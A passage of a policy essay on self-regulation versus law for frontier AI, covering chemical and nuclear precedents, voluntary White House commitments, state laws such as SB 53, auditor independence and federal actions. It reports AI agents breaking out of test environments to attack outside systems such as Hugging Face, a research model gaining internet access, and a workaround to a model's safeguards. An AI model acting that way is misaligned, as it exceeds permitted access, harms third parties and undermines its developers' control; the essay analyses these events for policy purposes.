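The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, but even that reduction would be worth $180 million a year.

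The difference probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while most of the harm from emissions falls on neighbors who may never connect it with the company. If the same is true of AI, companies will voluntarily fix the faults that annoy their customers and do less about harm to outsiders.

The association later required members to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Members may already have made the easy improvements, but the result is still a reason to doubt that auditors alone can solve the problem.

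Barnett and King found, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. The program seems to have protected members' reputations in years when they were reducing their emissions no faster than non-members, which complicates the claim that concern for reputation makes companies behave well.

### The nuclear operators' institute

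The US nuclear power industry is the most favorable example of self-regulation. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

The National Commission described how INPO worked in 2010, when there were 104 reactors at 66 sites. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, including experts on loan from other operators, inspected each site. An inspection took five or six weeks, including preparation and review, and ended in a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. Executives whose plants received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a grade of 5 meant the plant would be shut down.

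A bad grade also made insurance more expensive, because the operators' joint insurance company could see the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. An operator that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

INPO's most important test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where from 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

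According to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but by 2007 most plants had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

INPO published these figures about itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement it caused. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO did not prevent every serious failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The National Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently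 and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### What made the difference

| | Online privacy | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The FTC, by reading what websites posted | The companies themselves | Inspectors from INPO and other operators |
| Cost of doing badly | Little, unless a company's statements were false | Embarrassment among other members | Higher premiums, and possibly the chief executive's job |
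| Power behind it | An agency that could ask Congress for a law | Ordinary environmental law | An agency that could close the plant |
| Result | More notices, but few complete ones | Probably fewer accidents, but no faster cut in pollution | Large improvements, with an uncertain share due to INPO |

INPO had expert inspectors with access to the plants and a strong regulator behind it, and its members could not avoid the consequences of a bad grade. The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it, and gave examples of what happens without that oversight. In 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed." Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for coal ash, and in 2008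 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

The AI industry has some of the conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and one disaster could turn the public against all of them. But when INPO was founded in 1979, most utilities sold electricity in separate areas, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without helping a competitor. OpenAI would be far less willing to let Anthropic's engineers examine an unreleased model. AI companies also have no agreed definition of a safe model, whereas nuclear inspectors could at least count emergency shutdowns.

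Antitrust law is another obstacle because it limits agreements between competitors. King and Lenox give this as one reason why the chemical association did so little to punish its members. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they might have to persuade a court that they were protecting the public rather than their prices. A statute could make clear that such agreements are legal.

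### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

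In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores imply 17%.) The companies averaged 34.4% on inviting outsiders to report flaws.

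A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers counted only what a company had published about itself, and just one of the eight commitments required publication. A company might guard its model weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 companies barely develop models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their protections, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

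Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because half of them made no such models and received the points anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government.

The study cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum may have helped, or its members may have scored higher because they are large companies with more staff to do safety work and write about it.

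Vague wording was another problem. The companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and a company could say it had done so after hiring one more person. The White House also did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. The study's recommendations include defining what would count as keeping future commitments and having companies publish what they did, for example after six months.

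### Transparency and safety scores

Since then, independent groups have graded developers on transparency and risk management. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclosed about matters such as training data, risks and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the researchers had changed their criteria and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the average as 41, four points above the first edition in 2023. But some companies clearly became more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and did not publish a technical report for its main model, Llama 4. Google published its documentation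 for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

IBM scored 95 for transparency in the same year that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on whether a company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. If customers or investors reliably punished secrecy, the scores would probably be closer together.

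The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. In July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies on six areas of safety practice. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes the grades to create "reputational pressure", which supporters of self-regulation rely on.

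The grades are experts' judgments, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The institute also campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so its standard may be harsher than others would choose. Its ranking is still useful for comparing companies. So far there is little evidence that companies lose customers because of a poor grade.

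### Pledges that companies have weakened

In its most serious finding, the panel said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, which it called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Competition explains part of the retreat. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

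Companies can have good reasons to revise a policy. They wrote their first thresholds when nobody had much experience measuring dangerous abilities, and some of those thresholds were guesses. But a promise to stop at a danger threshold matters only when the company gets close to it, and revising the promise then defeats much of its purpose, even if the company announces the change.

Companies can change their own policies, which is a problem for the claim that people will see and punish broken promises. A company that weakens its policy before doing something the old version prohibited has not broken a promise. Critics then have to argue that the new policy is too lax, which is much harder to explain to customers than a plain breach.

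### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies reached the systems of outside organizations during tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did so from environments that were supposed to be secure. The companies had expertise and strong reasons to avoid such incidents, including their reputations and the risk of lawsuits, but the incidents still happened.

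OpenAI's next steps are better evidence for self-regulation. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires written, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

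No statute required OpenAI to stop its most advanced work for 11 days, and doing so was probably expensive. The company also acted within weeks, much faster than Congress. A regulator that knew less about the systems might have taken longer to decide what to stop.

However, OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and outsiders must largely take its word that the new controls work. The first round of changes did not prevent the September problem, which occurred only a month after the first pause. Keeping training off the live internet is a fairly obvious precaution, but the company made it a general rule only after the incidents. Investigations, lawsuits and talk of new laws may also have influenced the company, though nobody outside it can say how much.

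The public's view of such events is incomplete, since OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents that California alleges. Hiscott and colleagues note that the White House is also not releasing its framework for evaluating frontier models. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company meets the standard it has agreed to.

The White House has begun to add some outside checks. At its first meeting in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

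The companies are also due to hire their outside safety auditors by the end of December. How much these auditors achieve will depend on their access and independence. An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects, and whom the company can replace after a bad report, would resemble the certifiers in Responsible Care. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, spent two weeks inside each plant and told the federal regulator about serious problems. An AI auditor with similar access could, for example, try to break out of a test environment before the company puts a new model in it.

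### Whether statutes would age worse

Supporters of deference are right that rules about technology can become outdated quickly, as the 2023 computing threshold did. Strict rules can also delay benefits. If a law makes a company wait 90 days before using a stronger model, patients may wait that much longer for a drug the model helps find.

But legislators can make laws less likely to become outdated by setting a goal and leaving the method to the company or a regulator. A duty to keep test agents out of other people's computers, for example, would still apply when companies invent a new kind of agent. Company policies go out of date too, and companies sometimes update them by weakening their own requirements, as happened with the danger thresholds.

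Industries can also cause the delay they complain about. After an oil rig exploded in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. The National Commission reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, spent years resisting a similar requirement in the United States and favored voluntary practices. The US government adopted one only in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and almost two decades after Britain.

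### Who would write the rules

Some AI company employees, whose expertise is part of the case for deferring to the companies, have asked for government involvement. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signers are a small part of the industry's workforce, but they have little to gain commercially from slower progress.

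Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

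Amodei's position shows why each company might prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. A company that waits 90 days on its own gives its competitors a 90-day advantage. A law could bind all the American companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers, which is one reason the employees asked for an international effort.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or its largest firms, bends regulation to its own advantage (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026). The danger is real because large companies can afford rules that ruin small ones. If the law required an outside evaluation costing $5 million for each new model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice the expense, but a startup with $10 million would spend half its money on a single evaluation.

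Lawmakers can reduce this risk by applying the costly duties only to large developers, as the Great American AI Act would. It also matters whether a proposal would burden the company making it. Letting the government place evaluators inside Anthropic and block its training would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, although a company that already does much of this work would find it easier to comply.

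The same objection applies to self-regulation, probably with more force. If the government relies on "industry-led standards", the largest companies can likely devote the most staff and money to writing them. The National Commission described one possible result in offshore drilling, where the trade association that recommended safety practices also lobbied against stricter rules. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, because it believes this would damage its credibility.

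Parts of the AI industry have also spent heavily to influence who makes the laws. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without reporting new donations, and rival funds that favor AI safety had become a major force in the elections. Still, a company's public support for regulation may not match what its investors and executives pay for, so it helps to check which bills each of them supports.

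## How company promises become legal duties

A law can let AI companies write their own safety rules and still punish them for breaking those rules. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this arrangement, called enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their version, each company drafts rules for its own operations, and a government agency approves the draft or sends it back as too weak. The company then enforces these rules internally, while the agency checks that enforcement and can prosecute the company for violations.

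Ayres and Braithwaite thought this would produce rules that fit each company better than a general regulation could. But officials have to review a separate set of rules for every company. This is a smaller problem in frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier developers, but none requires an official to approve a company's rules. The table lists the duties a law can impose, from weakest to strongest.

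| Step | What the law requires | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Put its safety rules on its website | Ignore them |
| Follow | Do what its published rules require | Write vague rules, or weaken them |
| Report | Tell the government about incidents | Decide that an event doesn't count |
| Verify | Let an outsider check its compliance | Choose a lenient outsider |
| Get approval | Wait for the government's permission | Very little until it has permission |

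A purely voluntary promise ranks below all of these, although deception law can already punish a company that misleads its customers.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The act doesn't cover a model trained with less computing, however capable it is. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

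A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

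The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company decides how to address each subject, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

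Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the company can change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and tests show that its new model could. Unless its framework restricts such changes, the company could delete the promise, release the model the next day and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

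California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. No one has reported injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company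 in this way. Many of the other losses of control that California alleges may not have qualified either.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't. The act doesn't provide for inspections, so the state may depend on employees to reveal violations. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

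The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. But in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

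OpenAI wrote that wording itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A judge could treat a safety framework the same way, but SB 53 does not require this.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act drops the ban and copies much of SB 53 word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026.

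| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must follow their frameworks from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Statement a large developer must file to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
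| Strongest step | Report | Report | Verify |

New York is also creating an office within its banking and insurance regulator to administer its law. The office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, so it could fill some gaps without new legislation.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is a registration requirement rather than a license. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and nothing in the act lets the office refuse a complete filing because it thinks a model is dangerous.

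Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any significant departure from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls.

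The auditor compares the company's conduct with the act and the company's own framework. A company can therefore pass even if its framework sets a recklessly high threshold for danger, as long as it respects that threshold. Officials may also find it hard to check the auditor's work. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send the same version to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

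These laws could affect how developers act nationwide. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have effectively set a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives the current one a reason to be lenient. Few companies will need these audits, so an auditor that upsets one client may lose a large share of its potential business.

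California will exercise more control over verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the organizations' expertise and independence, and must develop procedures for suspending them over problems such as conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, again as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

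A developer gains only a little from using one of these verifiers. If someone sues over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original proposal would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI. That immunity would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to a careless company.

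Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

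For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly pass a plant, and their plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Rechecking an AI auditor is also harder, because the danger from an AI model is harder to measure than smoke.

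Illinois could adopt a similar system fairly easily. It will already be charging large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could add the cost of audits and assign the auditors itself. Developers would worry about showing trade secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, but the state could choose auditors from a list of vetted firms, perhaps including those that California designates.

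Verifiers may depend on developers for more than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. It still reported that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, so the credits don't seem to have softened its findings. But many groups could not afford such an investigation without the company's help.

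### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

The federal executive order of June 2, 2026 does not formally require developers to take any of the five steps, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify for review. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

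Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The government can send these letters without asking for public comment. It had previously used them to restrict chip sales to China, including Nvidia's, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

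Its legal authority was plausible but uncertain. When someone abroad uses Fable over the internet, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says it is unsettled whether the reply to a prompt counts as an export. Export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House passed a bill that would extend them to some of that use.

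The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Newsday, security experts wrote in a protest letter that Mythos was "quite good" at such work, but not uniquely good.

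The government relaxed the order in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that about two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that certain trusted partners could use Mythos without a license. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration.

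### Whether the voluntary review is a license

A license is permission to do something otherwise illegal. The June order does not create one under that definition, because a developer that releases its model without the review breaks no rule in the order. Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

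The argument depends on what developers can expect if they don't cooperate. If Sacks's account is right, the government asked Anthropic to act, Anthropic refused, and the government then made Anthropic's models unavailable. Any developer that saw this has a strong reason to seek approval first. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although that alone does not prove that it feared the same treatment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as evidence of an involuntary approval system. The foundation is a right-leaning think tank, so this criticism does not come only from the administration's usual opponents.

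There is a good case against calling this licensing. The Commerce Department used a power that existed before the June order, and it acted after Fable's release because of a particular alleged flaw. This was closer to recalling a faulty car than to requiring approval before a sale. The withdrawal lasted 19 days. The government reportedly did not finish its voluntary framework until August, so Anthropic's models cannot have failed a review under it. Some critics thought the order was too weak, including Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), who faults it in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* for not making the framework mandatory.

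The recall comparison works less well for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to the restrictions before a general release. For the few companies with the most capable models, the government's consent now seems valuable enough that the word "voluntary" is misleading. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a general system. It would be a clearer test if a developer openly skipped the review and released a comparable model without reprisal.

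The framework's secrecy is a problem whichever label is right. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments. In August, senators wrote to the administration asking for its process and standards for restricting models (Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). Under a formal licensing system, an applicant could at least read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal.

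Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favoritism. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the June letter was partly a punishment. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This difference in treatment doesn't prove a political motive, since officials may have thought Fable's safeguards were weaker.

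### Three bills in Congress

The three main bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026 would put much of this power into a statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would let a new regulator block dangerous models but differ in their other requirements.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It combines federal evaluations with the power to block a model but sets no binding safety standards, so a developer might find it hard to predict which models the regulator would block.

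Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring government approval before an advanced model is released. The difference between requiring approval and only allowing regulators to block a release matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If officials have no time to examine a model, the developer can release it under a law that only lets them block it, but has to wait under one that requires approval, unless that law sets a deadline for the decision.

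The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would avoid the problem of developers hiring their own auditors, but the government would have to recruit evaluators despite its lower pay. Under the bill, the government could also require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, a power no state has given its regulators.

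The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If agents broke into another company's computers during a test, as they did at Hugging Face, the victim would have a clearer claim than it has under consumer protection law. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

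### Weak standards and the advantage of large firms

Critics of enforced self-regulation can object that it gives legal force to weak company rules. It may even encourage companies to weaken those rules, especially if the penalties for breaking them are heavy. A developer that promises three weeks of outside testing for every model risks a penalty if it stops after two, but would risk very little if it had promised only "appropriate testing."

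The state laws only partly solve this problem. They require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, so a company cannot leave out the security of its model weights. Publication also lets researchers compare companies and notice when one weakens its rules. But a legislature could do more without designing every test itself. It could require each framework to name specific tests and the results that would stop a release, and let a regulator reject frameworks that are too vague. This would be closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

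Another objection is that such laws favor large firms, a form of the regulatory capture that Sacks warned about. The state laws largely avoid this because the full framework and the audit apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but training such a model probably costs tens of millions of dollars, so the paperwork adds little to the expense.

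The objection is more serious for approval, because a startup might run out of money while waiting for a decision. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for decisions and exempting models well behind the frontier.

Informal approval can favor large firms too. When the government vets the first customers for a model, as it did with GPT-5.6, an approved bank or software company can use the model before its smaller competitors. Those competitors cannot easily challenge their exclusion because the government has not published criteria for approval.
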